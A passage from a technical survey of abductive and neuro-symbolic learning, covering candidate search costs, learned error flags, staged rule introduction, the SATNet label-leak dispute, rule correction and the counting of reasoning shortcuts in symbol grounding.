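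Seibt and colleagues compared the hard and soft versions in their system, EM-NeSy, on sums of two four-digit numbers. The soft version got 92.5% of the sums right and the hard version 33.4%, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points between runs. They attribute the difference to hard EM often settling into poor local optima. These outcome accuracies look lower than the symbol accuracies above because one misread digit usually makes a sum wrong. A network that reads each image with 99% accuracy gets all eight in a sum right about 92% of the time.

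Soft labels do not require a list of candidates. Seibt and colleagues also used belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between neighbouring parts of a problem and is exact when the connections form a tree. With it, they trained on 100-digit numbers in 8.5 minutes, with a peak memory use of 36 gigabytes. Sending gradients through the same calculation took 36.3 minutes and 91 gigabytes. The trained system got only 9.2% of the 100-digit sums right, but each sum contains 200 images, so this corresponds to reading nearly 99% of the digits correctly.

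On other tasks the weights have to be approximate. Early in training, a network will almost never produce a valid Sudoku grid, so sampling grids and keeping only the valid ones leaves almost nothing to learn from. Seibt and colleagues instead weighted each sampled grid by the share of constraints it satisfies, where a constraint might be that two particular cells in the same row differ. On 4 × 4 grids, this method correctly classified 86.3% of grids as valid or invalid after 1.4 minutes of training, while belief propagation reached 89.7% in 21 minutes. On 9 × 9 grids, belief propagation failed and sampling classified only 53.3% correctly, even though there are only two possible answers.

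He and colleagues report 7.6% symbol accuracy for DeepProbLog on one-digit sums of photographs, against 72.8% for A3BL. But Seibt and colleagues proved that exact soft labels produce the same gradient as DeepProbLog's loss. The limit of 32 candidates makes no difference here, because a one-digit sum has at most ten. The gap must come from details such as the temperature, the batch size or the software, so it isn't evidence that weighting candidates is a better principle.

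EM does not guarantee correct symbols either. It climbs towards a local maximum of the probability of the outcome labels, and it can reach such a maximum with wrong symbols that explain those labels. He and colleagues also derived a bound under which the error shrinks as the data grow, but their argument assumes that the candidates' weights are correct, and those weights come from the network being trained.

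### How the search grows

Suppose an example has $m$ symbols and each can take $N$ values. There are then $N^m$ possible assignments, and one more symbol multiplies the number by $N$. The outcome label rules out many of them, but usually too few to keep pace. When two numbers each gain a digit, the possible assignments increase a hundredfold, while the possible sums increase only about tenfold. The average number of candidates per sum therefore rises tenfold:

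| Digits per number | Images | Possible assignments | Average candidates per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 8 | 100,000,000 | 5,000 |

A yes-or-no outcome rules out even less. Ten chess pieces of six possible types can be labeled in about 60 million ways, and one of the two answers must be consistent with at least half of them.

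Listing the candidates is only one source of cost. Deciding which readings to blank is another, since $m$ readings allow $2^m$ choices. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction*, write the time for one round of abductive learning as

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{learn}} + n_{\text{query}} \, T_{\text{logic}},$$

where $n_{\text{query}}$ is the number of times the system consults the rules. One consultation usually takes much longer than one update of the network, and older search methods need hundreds per round.

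### Predicting which readings are wrong

Training a network to find the errors can avoid most of these consultations. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, add a second output layer to the perception model that outputs 1 for each reading that is probably wrong and 0 for each that is probably right. The system blanks the readings marked 1 and calls the logic program once to fill them in.

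The flags have no labels, so training rewards flags that remove conflicts with the rules. In Sudoku, a grid scores one point for each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes that has no repeated digit, and ten more if the grid has no conflicts at all. A full grid with one wrong digit has a repeat in that digit's row, column and box, so it scores 24. Flagging the wrong digit raises the score to 37, for a reward of 13. A standard method called REINFORCE then makes the same flags more probable in proportion to the reward, without needing a gradient from the logic program.

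If the network flagged all 81 digits, it would earn the same reward and leave the logic program to solve an empty grid. A second loss term prevents this by penalising the network when the average share of readings it keeps falls below a set level (80% in these experiments).

The main test was a Sudoku puzzle written in 81 handwritten digits, with 0 for an empty cell. The network had to output a complete solution, which the logic program then repaired. The same network and logic program were combined with four ways of finding errors:

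| Way of finding errors | Errors found | Puzzles solved | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by earlier abductive learning | – | – | more than an hour |
| Flag the least confident 20% of readings | 82.6% | 64.3% | 0.24 |
| Separate detector trained on artificial data | 95.9% | 82.7% | 0.26 |
| Abductive Reflection | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.22 |

Low confidence in a reading was a poor guide to whether it conflicted with the rules, and confidence can also be a poor guide when a system chooses between candidates. Earlier abductive learning ran out of time because there are $2^{81}$ ways to choose which of the 81 readings to blank out. Hu, Dai and colleagues estimate that one puzzle can require consulting the rules more than a billion times.

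Repairing misread digits helps even when the classifier is accurate. A fully trained digit classifier with 99.6% accuracy, followed by an ordinary Sudoku solver, solved only 67.8% of the puzzles. The classifier reads all 81 images in a puzzle correctly only about 72% of the time, and a single misread digit can leave the solver with no solution.

The gain in speed depends on the logic program. For puzzles typed as numbers, the flags cut a fast solver's time from 0.227 seconds to 0.217 but lowered its accuracy from 100% to 97.4%. With a slower program, they cut the time from 106 seconds to 32. These experiments show that learned flags make repairs faster, but they also trained the network on complete, labelled solutions, so they don't test whether a network can learn its symbols from outcome labels.

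Jia and colleagues keep a small search instead of using a single set of flags. A second network takes the whole row of predicted probabilities and estimates how likely each predicted label is to be wrong. An algorithm then lists the most probable error patterns in order, and the system tries them one by one.

For the guess (3, 3), suppose the second network gives an error probability of 0.2 for the first reading and 0.6 for the second. The most probable pattern is that only the second is wrong, at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Marking the second reading as right instead multiplies 0.48 by 0.4/0.6, which gives 0.32 for no errors. Marking the first as wrong instead multiplies 0.48 by 0.2/0.8, which gives 0.12 for two errors. Jia and colleagues proved that when the patterns are listed from most to least probable, each one after the first differs from some earlier pattern in a single reading, so the algorithm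 can find the next most probable pattern without scoring all of them. A row of ten symbols has 1,024 patterns, and their system checked only five of them against the rules.

The second network trains on whichever pattern agrees best with the rules, so it gets better at predicting where the errors are. It can also train beforehand on rows of symbols that were correct until a program replaced some of the symbols at random.

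They tested this on equation tasks like those of Dai and colleagues, in which the system also has to discover calculation rules. Each method could consult the rules only five times per round. With ordinary digits, the new method finished with 96.7% outcome accuracy, and most of its rivals with between 61% and 77%. (One rival's reported final accuracy is higher than its reported best, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) With random characters, the new method scored 71.5% against 68.7% for the best rival, and with handwritten mathematical signs, 72.0% against 71.3%. Its advantage was therefore large on only one of the three datasets. The limit of five consultations also favoured the new method, which was designed to need very few, and the comparison did not account for running time.

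### Introducing the rules in stages

Better searching leaves the same candidate labels to choose from. Hu, Li and colleagues reduce the number of candidates by giving the system only part of the knowledge base at first. Their method, C-ABL, builds a graph of the rules, with an arrow from one rule to another if the second uses the first one's conclusion. For each symbol, it collects the rules that mention it and any others needed to reach an outcome. It sorts these groups so that simpler rules come before those that build on them, then adds them in stages until the full knowledge base is in use. Each stage contains all the rules needed to reason about its symbols.

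Suppose the digits enter two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. The third stage uses only 0 to 5, so a sum of 8 has three candidates, (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3), instead of the nine it would have with all ten digits. The system moves to the next stage once its accuracy on every current symbol is better than guessing.

Hu, Li and colleagues prove a stronger bound, where the number of candidates at each stage depends only on the newly introduced symbols. With two new digits and two images, the bound would allow at most $2^2 = 4$ candidates. But a sum of 5 has six candidates among the digits 0 to 5, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). The bound makes sense only if the system has already settled the earlier digits, which requires more than accuracy slightly better than guessing.

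In the experiments, staging saved the most time on longer sums. The table gives symbol accuracy and total training time for sums of photographs.

| Numbers | Highest confidence | All candidates, weighted | Rules in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal, 1 digit | 70.1%, 13 min | 72.1%, 21 min | 71.8%, 16 min |
| Decimal, 4 digits | 73.1%, 254 min | 73.3%, 291 min | 76.3%, 133 min |
| Hexadecimal, 1 digit | 60.9%, 21 min | 22.5%, 31 min | 63.0%, 16 min |
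| Hexadecimal, 3 digits | 64.1%, 100 min | 65.8%, 110 min | 66.7%, 56 min |

On one-digit decimal sums, staging was slower than choosing the most confident candidate, but on chessboards labelled only by whether any piece attacks another, it raised accuracy from about 75% to 86.8%. Another test used 687 court records, with a language model that identified factors such as "repeat offense" and a legal knowledge base that derived the sentence. After pretraining on 10% of the data, staging raised the F1 score, which balances missed factors against false ones, from 0.895 to 0.904. This gain was smaller than the variation between runs, though training needed about a fifth less text to converge.

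Some of these gains may come from extra information. At each stage, C-ABL trains on examples whose true symbols all belong to that stage, and picking those examples requires knowledge of the symbol labels, which weak supervision is supposed to do without. For example, when the digits are restricted to 0 and 1, a sum of 2 must be 1 + 1, which effectively labels both images.

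## When the rules are incomplete, wrong or unknown

Most of the systems described so far start from a complete and correct knowledge base. The main exception is Dai and colleagues' 2019 system, which learned some calculation rules instead of being given them. In many fields, nobody has written the rules down, or some of the written rules are false.

### Two unknowns that can cancel out

A system has to know which symbols occur in its examples to learn a rule from them, but it has to know the rule to learn the symbols from outcome labels. When it knows neither, a mistake in one can make a mistake in the other hard to detect.

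Suppose each example consists of pictures of two switches, and the outcome label records whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on only when both switches are up. A learner that starts from nothing may get the two names the wrong way round:

| Switches | Lamp | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | on | down, down |
| up, down | off | down, up |
| down, up | off | up, down |
| down, down | off | up, up |

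If the learner already has the rule "the lamp is on when both switches are up", the first row exposes the swap. If it also has to learn the rule, it can arrive at "the lamp is on when both switches are down" and get every row right, so more pictures of switches and lamps will never reveal the error.

The same thing happens with any number of symbols. Let $g$ be the rule that turns symbols into outcomes, and let $\sigma$ be any renaming of the symbols. If the network's mapping changes to $f'(x) = \sigma(f(x))$ and the rule changes to $g'(z) = g(\sigma^{-1}(z))$, then

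$$g'(f'(x)) = g(f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Determining the names requires information beyond the outcome labels. A few labelled pictures would be enough, and so would a restriction on the rules. For example, if the rules may mention "up" but neither "down" nor "not", no rule fits the swapped reading.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study such failures in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They call them joint reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong symbols, wrong rules or both still produce correct outcomes. The paper examines concept-based models, which are networks that map an input to named symbols and then use a learned second stage, often a simple weighted sum, to predict the outcome from those symbols.

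A joint shortcut can also discard information. Suppose the outcome label records whether two digits have an odd sum, and the network reads every even digit as a 3 and every odd digit as a 5. This fails under the correct rule, because 3 + 5 is even. But every outcome is right under the rule "the sum is odd when the two symbols differ", even though 5 is the only digit the network reads correctly. The errors appear when somebody reuses the network or the rule, or when the inputs change. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model with a joint shortcut predicts perfectly in training but then predicts −1 for a new combination of an even and an odd digit.

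Bortolotti and colleagues derived conditions under which the data determine both the symbols and the rules. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when combined with several remedies. Labelling some symbols and training on several tasks at once both helped, but did not remove every joint shortcut.

### Learning a program and its symbols together

*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) presents Meta_Abd, a system that learns short recursive logic programs rather than just filling in a calculation table. It does this while training a network to read the images. Like the 2019 system, it searches for rules and symbols that together explain the outcomes. Here the rules are a program $H$, and the symbols are written $z$.

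Suppose images of a 1, a 2 and a 3 come with the outcome 6. If the network reads them correctly, a program that adds the digits gives 6, and so does one that multiplies them. If the network misreads the 1 as a 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also gives 6.

Meta_Abd picks a candidate program first and uses it to narrow down the symbols. For three images $a$, $b$ and $c$ with the outcome 6, a program that keeps a running total produces the constraints $a + b = n$ and $n + c = 6$. A constraint solver then considers only digits that satisfy them. If the network assigns high probability to 2 and 3 as the first two digits, the third must be 1, even if the network's prediction for that image is uncertain. Dai and Muggleton also tried sampling the digits first and then searching for a program to fit them, which took many more inference steps.

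The system scores each combination of program and symbols by

$$\text{score}(H, z) = \frac{6}{(\pi \, c(H))^2} \; P_\theta(z \mid x),$$

where $c(H)$ is the size of the program and $P_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the symbols. A program twice as long therefore needs symbols four times as probable to win. The network trains on the symbols of the winning combination, and the cycle repeats.

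Meta_Abd builds its new programs from the operations it is given, which are list operations and ordinary addition, multiplication and equality. These operations tie the symbols to the intended digits. If the network swapped 3 and 8, the matching program would need a version of addition with those digits swapped too, and the system has no short way to write one.

Dai and Muggleton trained it on 3,000 sequences of two to five handwritten digits, each labelled only with its sum, and repeated each experiment five times. The table compares it with an LSTM and an LSTM that has built-in arithmetic units. The last three columns give the average error in the predicted sum for sequences of each length.

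| System | Digit accuracy | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with arithmetic units | 7.0% | 6.1 | 29.9 | 435.4 |
| Meta_Abd | 95.3% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Meta_Abd, network pretrained on one image per digit | 98.1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

On long rows, the plain LSTM did no better than a program that always answers 0, which would be off by about 450 on average for a hundred random digits. When the labels were products, Meta_Abd reached 97.7% digit accuracy. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct program and only had to train the network, reached 93.6% on products, but on sums it did not finish training within 72 hours.

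The pretrained network started at only 20% to 35% accuracy, but this was enough to improve the results on sums. A sum usually has more explanations than a product, so training on sums gets stuck more often.

In the second experiment, the system had to sort images of five different digits from large to small. It first learned what "sorted" means from fewer than 20 sorted rows, using a network that compares two images. The setup did not specify whether this network should learn "greater than" or "less than". The system then wrote a program that tries arrangements until it finds a sorted one. It put 91.8% of new rows of five in exactly the right order, and 87.4% of rows of seven, a length it had never trained on. NeuralSort, a neural network with a built-in sorting operation, scored 88.3% and 80.5% on the same two tests.

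### Starting with no rules at all

Thoma and colleagues removed the helpful building blocks. Each of their examples is a row of eight handwritten digits, in which a 1 means a statement is true and a 2 means it is false. A hidden list of prioritised rules determines the yes-or-no label. The learner starts with an empty rule list and an untrained network. In each generation, a program makes several copies of the current system, most of them with a new or simplified rule. It trains every copy and keeps one that performs well. Across 150 runs with 30 hidden rule lists, the median final system got about 99% of outcomes right.

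Some runs got stuck for many generations on a shortcut that involved both the rules and the network, though most eventually escaped. If a copy acquired a rule such as "if the first and second statements are true, answer yes", its network could learn to read every image as a 1. The rule then always applied, so the system scored a point for every example labelled "yes".

The outcome score doesn't measure whether the networks read a 1 as "true". The rules may contain negations freely, so a network that swaps the two readings can get the same score with a list in which every condition is reversed, as with the switches. An ordinary network trained directly from images to answers also had a median accuracy above 98%, with far less computation. The extra computation produces rules that people can read, but a reader who assumes that "true" stands for a 1 could take each condition to mean its opposite.

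### Rules for generating pictures

*Generating by Understanding* (Peng, Zha and colleagues, 2023) used abduction to train an image generator, AbdGen. AbdGen has a codebook like the one in vector quantisation, except that each entry represents a value of a symbol, such as the video game character Mario's position on a map. A logic program computes the next positions, and the generator draws them in the style of a given picture.

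When the rules were known, abduction replaced most of the symbol labels. AbdGen identified 86.9% of the symbols in the Mario pictures when 5% of the training data had symbol labels, 94.0% when 10% did, and 100% when all of it did.

When the system also had to learn the rule, correct examples were not enough. Suppose Mario always goes right as far as he can and then up. The rule "Mario goes right or up" fits all the same sequences but is less specific. Sequences that break the true rule could eliminate this looser one, but the learner also has to assign symbols to the pictures in those sequences, and it can get them wrong in a way that fits the looser rule. For example, it could label the pictures as if Mario never moved in any incorrect sequence, which the looser rule also forbids. AbdGen prevents this by giving each picture in an incorrect sequence the same symbol as the most similar picture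 in the correct sequences.

The table shows how often each system found the right rule. The second task was to order photographs of faces by age and gender, and the third was to work out the order of objects in a series of generated images.

| Task | Meta_Abd | AbdGen |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | 0% | 83% |
| Faces | 0% | 97% |
| Objects | 48% | 82% |

In the Mario task, 89% of Meta_Abd's rules were true but too vague. Meta_Abd cannot use incorrect sequences, so much of the gap comes from the extra information in those sequences and might not appear between two systems with the same data.

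### What SATNet had learned

A dispute about Sudoku shows how easily a system can appear to have grounded its symbols by itself. It began with *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. The layer is based on MAXSAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible. SATNet replaces the true-or-false values with continuous vectors, so gradient training can adjust the conditions themselves.

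SATNet learned the rules of Sudoku from 9,000 solved puzzles typed as numbers and completed 98.3% of new ones. The team then replaced the numbers with handwritten digits and put an image-reading network in front of SATNet. The combined system solved 63.2% of new puzzles, while a purely convolutional network solved practically none. The team estimated that the system could solve at most about 75%, because a classifier with 99.2% accuracy has about that chance of reading all 36 or so given digits correctly. The system seemed to have learned the digits and the rules together, without labels for the images. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading conference.

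*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that SATNet's published code gave the network image labels during training. Training compared all 81 cells of the output with the solved grid, including the cells given in the puzzle. For typed puzzles this makes no difference, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged. For handwritten puzzles it copies the network's reading of them, so the comparison gives the network the correct digit for each image. Across 9,000 puzzles, this provides roughly 326,000 digit labels.

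When Chang and colleagues excluded the given cells from the comparison, accuracy on handwritten puzzles fell to 0%, even on the training puzzles, and the network never read digits better than chance. Typed puzzles were unaffected. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the network learned to classify digits before the layer began to solve puzzles.

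They also proposed a much easier test, in which the system reads one handwritten digit and switches on the matching one of ten outputs. With one standard setting, SATNet averaged 19.9% accuracy, while a network with ordinary layers in its place averaged 72.1%. Careful tuning raised SATNet's accuracy to 99.1%. The test checks whether perception and reasoning can learn together at all, but not whether perception gives each digit the correct label, because a system that consistently swaps the digits' labels still passes if the SATNet layer learns the matching connections.

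Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got the system to work without the leak. They first sorted the images into nine groups by appearance, which put about 95% of them with the right digit, and trained the image-reading network to recognise the groups. The groups had arbitrary names, but this doesn't prevent SATNet from learning Sudoku, whose rules stay the same under any renaming. The remaining problem was to match groups to digits, and for this they used the typed solutions for the empty cells. For group $i$ and digit $j$, they computed

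$$M_{ij} = \exp\!\left[ -\mathrm{BCE}(y_j, \hat y_i) \right],$$

where $y_j$ marks the empty cells that contain $j$ in the solution, $\hat y_i$ gives SATNet's probability of group $i$ in each of those cells, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how badly the two disagree. The entry is 1 for a perfect match. At this stage SATNet filled only 22% of cells correctly, but that was enough to reveal the matching. Training then continued with the right names.

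| Handwritten Sudoku | Labels for the given digits? | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet as published, 2019 | Yes, by accident | 63.2% |
| Rerun by Chang and colleagues, average of ten runs | Yes, by accident | 11.9% |
| The same, labels removed | No | 0% |
| Topan and colleagues, 2021 | No | 64.8% |
| Recurrent Transformer, 2023 | No | 93.5% |

The repair depends on grouping the images accurately in the first step. The rest of the procedure failed when grouping accuracy was below about 88%, which happened in four of ten runs. The procedure would also be harder to apply to images that do not fall into obvious groups.

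The last row comes from *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023). Their transformer passes the puzzle through the same layer dozens of times and needs no separate grouping step. It beats the supposed ceiling of 75% because it can still solve a puzzle after misreading a digit. As Topan and colleagues had pointed out, two identical digits in one row show that at least one reading is wrong. On a harder set, with as few as 17 given digits, the transformer solved 75.6% of puzzles, while SATNet solved none with or without the repair. The transformer's rules are hidden in its weights, however, so there is no list of conditions for a person to inspect.

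The published system learned its digits from labels and scored 63.2%, and the repaired system scored almost the same, 64.8%, without those labels. Determining whether a system grounded its own symbols therefore requires examining what information the network received during training. The repaired system still got the names of the digits from people, through the typed solutions.

### Doing without outcome labels

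In *Verification Learning*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that digit addition also leaks labels, because a sum of 0 can only come from two 0s and a sum of 18 from two 9s. The comparison with SATNet is a little unfair, since these sums are openly part of the task. But success on addition is weaker evidence of success on problems without such clues.

Their method uses the rules but no outcome labels. An example might be a row of images showing 9 + 8 = 17, with the answer handwritten too. Besides the images, the learner is given only the fact that the equation is correct. Of the 10,000 ways to read four digits, 100 give a correct equation, so every example has the same 100 candidate readings.

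The system checks the possible readings from most to least probable and accepts the first that satisfies the rules. It needs only a function that returns "valid" or "invalid", whereas abductive learning normally needs a program that can work backwards from an outcome. The system can therefore use many more kinds of knowledge.

A network can satisfy the rules trivially by reading every image as a 0, which always produces the correct equation 0 + 0 = 00. Jia and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the network's output until each symbol appears about as often as it does in reality.

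Whether the rules can then identify the symbols depends on the rules' symmetries, which are the renamings of symbols that turn every valid row into another valid row. Addition has none. The equation 0 + 0 = 00 holds only if 0 is read as 0. If the network read every 1 as a 2, then 1 + 1 = 02 would force it to read 2 as 4, and the next two doublings would force it to read 4 as 8 and 8 as 16, which is not a digit. Sudoku allows every renaming of its nine digits, so a network that had separated them perfectly would still have to guess their names and would get one in nine right on average. The method worked on addition, sorted sequences, matching strings and chessboards.

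### False rules and missing symbols

A knowledge base supplied by people may be wrong, and abduction then turns its errors into training labels. Suppose the driving rules list a red light as the only reason to stop, omitting pedestrians. Abduction then assigns the label "red light" to every example marked "stop". If one stop in ten was for a pedestrian at a green light, one in ten of these labels is false, and the network learns to classify scenes with pedestrians as "red light".

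A missing symbol does similar damage. If the list of digits omits 7, images of a 7 and a 9 labelled with the sum 16 can only be explained as 8 + 8, and both images become training examples of an 8. The system never reports a problem, because every sum from 0 to 18 still has at least one candidate pair.

Guo and Li (2023), in *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets*, check the rules against data. Rough sets are a mathematical tool for describing categories when the available features cannot fully separate them. For a rule "if A, then B", they compute

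$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of examples with both A and B}}{\text{number of examples with A}},$$

and correct or delete the rule if the result is too low. They also remove conditions that make no difference and look for new rules, including negative ones such as "an animal that walks upright is not a tiger".

In the driving example, the rule "if the car stops, there is a red light" would have a confidence of 90%, which might well be enough to keep it. That figure also requires true symbol labels. If the labels came from abduction with the same rule, its confidence would be 100%, because abduction chooses labels that satisfy the rule. Guo and Li start from labelled examples but later add abduced ones, so if a false rule passes the first check, the labels abduced with it can then raise its confidence.

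One test of the method used photographs of ten kinds of animal, described by features such as "furry" and "horns", and deliberately included false and redundant rules. With labels for 10% of the images, the method classified 68.5% correctly, against 30.5% for MixMatch and 13.2% for FixMatch, two standard methods for learning from partly labelled data. With labels for all the images, it scored 76.8% and an ordinary network 76.5%, so the rules helped only when labels were scarce. This advantage may be overstated, because the reported settings amount to about 450 training steps, very few for MixMatch and FixMatch.

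Rules can also come from an existing source. *Enabling Abductive Learning to Exploit Knowledge Graph* mines them from a knowledge graph, a large general database of things and their relations, and discards those irrelevant to the task. A language model can be used instead. Thoma and colleagues describe ChatABL, a 2023 system that turns visual features into logical facts in ordinary language and has a language model reason about them. Using a language model this way removes the need to write a knowledge base, but also removes the guarantee that the revised symbols entail the outcome.

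### Sentencing for theft

Criminal sentencing is a natural application because courts publish their sentences and the law roughly defines how a sentence depends on the facts of the case. The symbols are facts such as a repeat offence or a confession, as in the test of staged rules on court records.

Suppose the rules set 10 months for the amount stolen, add two for a repeat offence and subtract one for a confession. A sentence of 12 months then implies a repeat offence without a confession, and 11 months implies both. But judges have discretion, and if a lenient judge gives 11 months to a repeat offender who never confessed, abduction wrongly infers a confession.

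Guo and Li tested their method on court judgments in theft cases collected for an earlier system, semi-supervised abductive learning. The task was to predict the sentence in each case, with 10% of the data labelled.

| Method | Knowledge base | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | None | 0.894 | 1.252 |
| Rough sets | Empty at the start | 0.875 | 1.239 |
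| Semi-supervised abductive learning | Complete | 0.825 | 1.147 |
| Rough sets | Complete | 0.824 | 1.138 |

Legal rules written by people cut the average error by about 8% compared with linear regression, while rules the system found itself cut it by about 2%. With a complete knowledge base, correcting the rules made almost no difference. Guo and Li don't report the unit of the error or the variation between runs, so the smaller gain could be chance. The scores measure only the predicted sentence, so a model could score well while attributing confessions to the wrong defendants.

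## Right answers from wrong symbols

A network can predict outcomes accurately from wrong symbols, even when the rules are complete and correct. The same outcome often follows from several sets of symbols, and an outcome label doesn't distinguish the true set from the others. Marconato and colleagues informally define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system predicts accurate outcomes that comply with the rules but grounds its symbols incorrectly.

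Ordinary image classifiers also take shortcuts, such as recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. This shortcut depends on an accident in the training data, and pictures without the watermark can correct it. But a reasoning shortcut can persist even when the training set has no errors and includes every possible combination of symbols, because the right and wrong symbols lead to the same outcome in every example.

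### Changing the symbols but not the outcome

To make this exact, write $z$ for the true symbols of an input and $g(z)$ for the outcome that the rules assign to them. A perception model that makes its mistakes consistently acts like a map $\alpha$, which turns the true symbols $z$ into the predicted symbols $\alpha(z)$. For a model that makes no mistakes, $\alpha(z) = z$. Let $S$ be the set of symbol combinations that occur in training. The map is a reasoning shortcut if

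$$g(\alpha(z)) = g(z) \;\text{ for every } z \in S, \quad\text{but}\quad \alpha(z) \neq z \;\text{ for some } z .$$

The first condition requires the right outcome for every training example. The second also covers combinations outside $S$, so a model that assigns the wrong symbols only to a combination absent from training still has a shortcut by this definition. The definition assumes that each input shows its symbols unambiguously and that the rules give exactly one outcome for each combination.

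Suppose a digit addition task has only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A shared perception model could learn these readings:

| Image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted digit | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

It then computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both outcomes are right even though all four digits are wrong. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six to read the second, so 60 maps fit. One is the intended map, and the other 59 are shortcuts.

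The driving rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule is symmetric in these two symbols, a model that reads every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still stops in exactly the right scenes. So does a model that reports "red light, no pedestrian" whenever it sees a hazard of either kind. If the network can read the whole scene at once, it can map each of the three symbol combinations that require a stop to any of the three. This gives $3^3 = 27$ maps, including 26 shortcuts that more driving footage cannot eliminate.

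The third case is "exclusive or" on two bits, where the outcome is 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each of the four combinations therefore has two readings that preserve its outcome, so $2^4 = 16$ of the 256 possible maps fit, and 15 of those are shortcuts.

A shared perception model reads one bit at a time, so it can only keep each bit, flip it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The last two fail because they make the bits look equal even when they differ. Flipping both bits is the only shortcut that works, because it preserves whether they differ and so gives the right outcome every time, even though the model misreads every symbol.

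### How many maps fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived the general count behind these examples. With the intended map subtracted, the number of shortcuts is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\, g(\alpha(z)) = g(z) \text{ for every } z \in S \,\big] \; - \; 1 ,$$

where $A$ is the set of maps that the network can express, and the bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. A task has shortcuts when $N$ is above zero. Four things control the number.

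**The rules** determine $g$. With two yes-or-no symbols and the rule "or", as in the driving task, there are 26 shortcuts. If the outcome were instead $2z_1 + z_2$, each of the four combinations would give a different outcome (0, 1, 2 or 3), so there would be no shortcuts.

**The combinations seen in training** make up $S$, and each new one adds a condition that a map must meet. If we add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums above, the model must read a 5 as 5, because both images in the first new pair get the same reading and must add up to 10. It must then read a 4 as 4 to get the sum 9, a 3 as 3 to get 8, and a 2 as 2 to get 5. The two added examples reduce the number of shortcuts from 59 to zero.

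**The training objective** determines what counts as a good fit. The usual loss requires only correct outcomes, so it allows a map that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. This map would do badly if a second network also had to redraw each image from its symbol and handwriting style, because the symbol 4 could stand for either a 2 or a 5. But the readings in the table above would still pass, as would every other map that gives the four digits different names. In total, 36 of the 60 maps would pass.

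**The maps that the network can express** make up $A$, and restricting them can greatly reduce how many fit the training data. If an outcome has $M$ candidates and all of them occur in training, an unrestricted network can map each one to any of the $M$, which multiplies the number of fitting maps by $M^M$. In full digit addition, a sum of 9 alone has ten candidates, and a network that reads both images together has about $5 \times 10^{78}$ fitting maps. A shared perception model leaves only the intended map, because pairs of equal digits, such as 4 + 4 = 8, determine each digit separately.

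The formula does not depend on the training method. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks treat uncertain symbols differently, but when the network is certain of its symbols, any symbols that entail the outcome satisfy all three. They therefore have the same shortcuts in that case. Abductive learning has them too, because it revises the network's symbols only when they fail to entail the outcome label. A model with such a shortcut passes that check on every training example, so the system keeps the model's symbols and trains the network on them as if they were correct.

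The formula also leaves out models that give symbols probabilities between 0 and 1. In every scene that requires a stop, a network could give a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, 0.5, or any other value from 0 to 1. "Stop" follows in each case, so there are infinitely many such models. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the assumptions above, every model with a perfect fit is a mixture of the maps that the formula counts.

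### How often trained models take a shortcut

Even when many maps fit, training may not end on a wrong one. Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does on "exclusive or" with three bits, where the outcome is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. They gave the network the true bits as input, so there was nothing to misperceive, and included all eight combinations in training. For each of three methods, they trained models until 30 fit almost perfectly, then checked the symbols. They did the same for digit addition with every pair of digits.

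| Share of models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each symbol read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row fits the count for a shared perception model. When there are two bits, flipping both preserves the outcome, but flipping all three bits turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, so that shortcut no longer works.

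Reading each symbol separately does not prevent misreadings when training leaves out some combinations. The MNIST-EvenOdd task includes only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits in training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can misread the even digits as odd ones and still get every training sum right, for example by reading 4 + 8 as 9 + 3. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) counted 35 shortcuts in this task.

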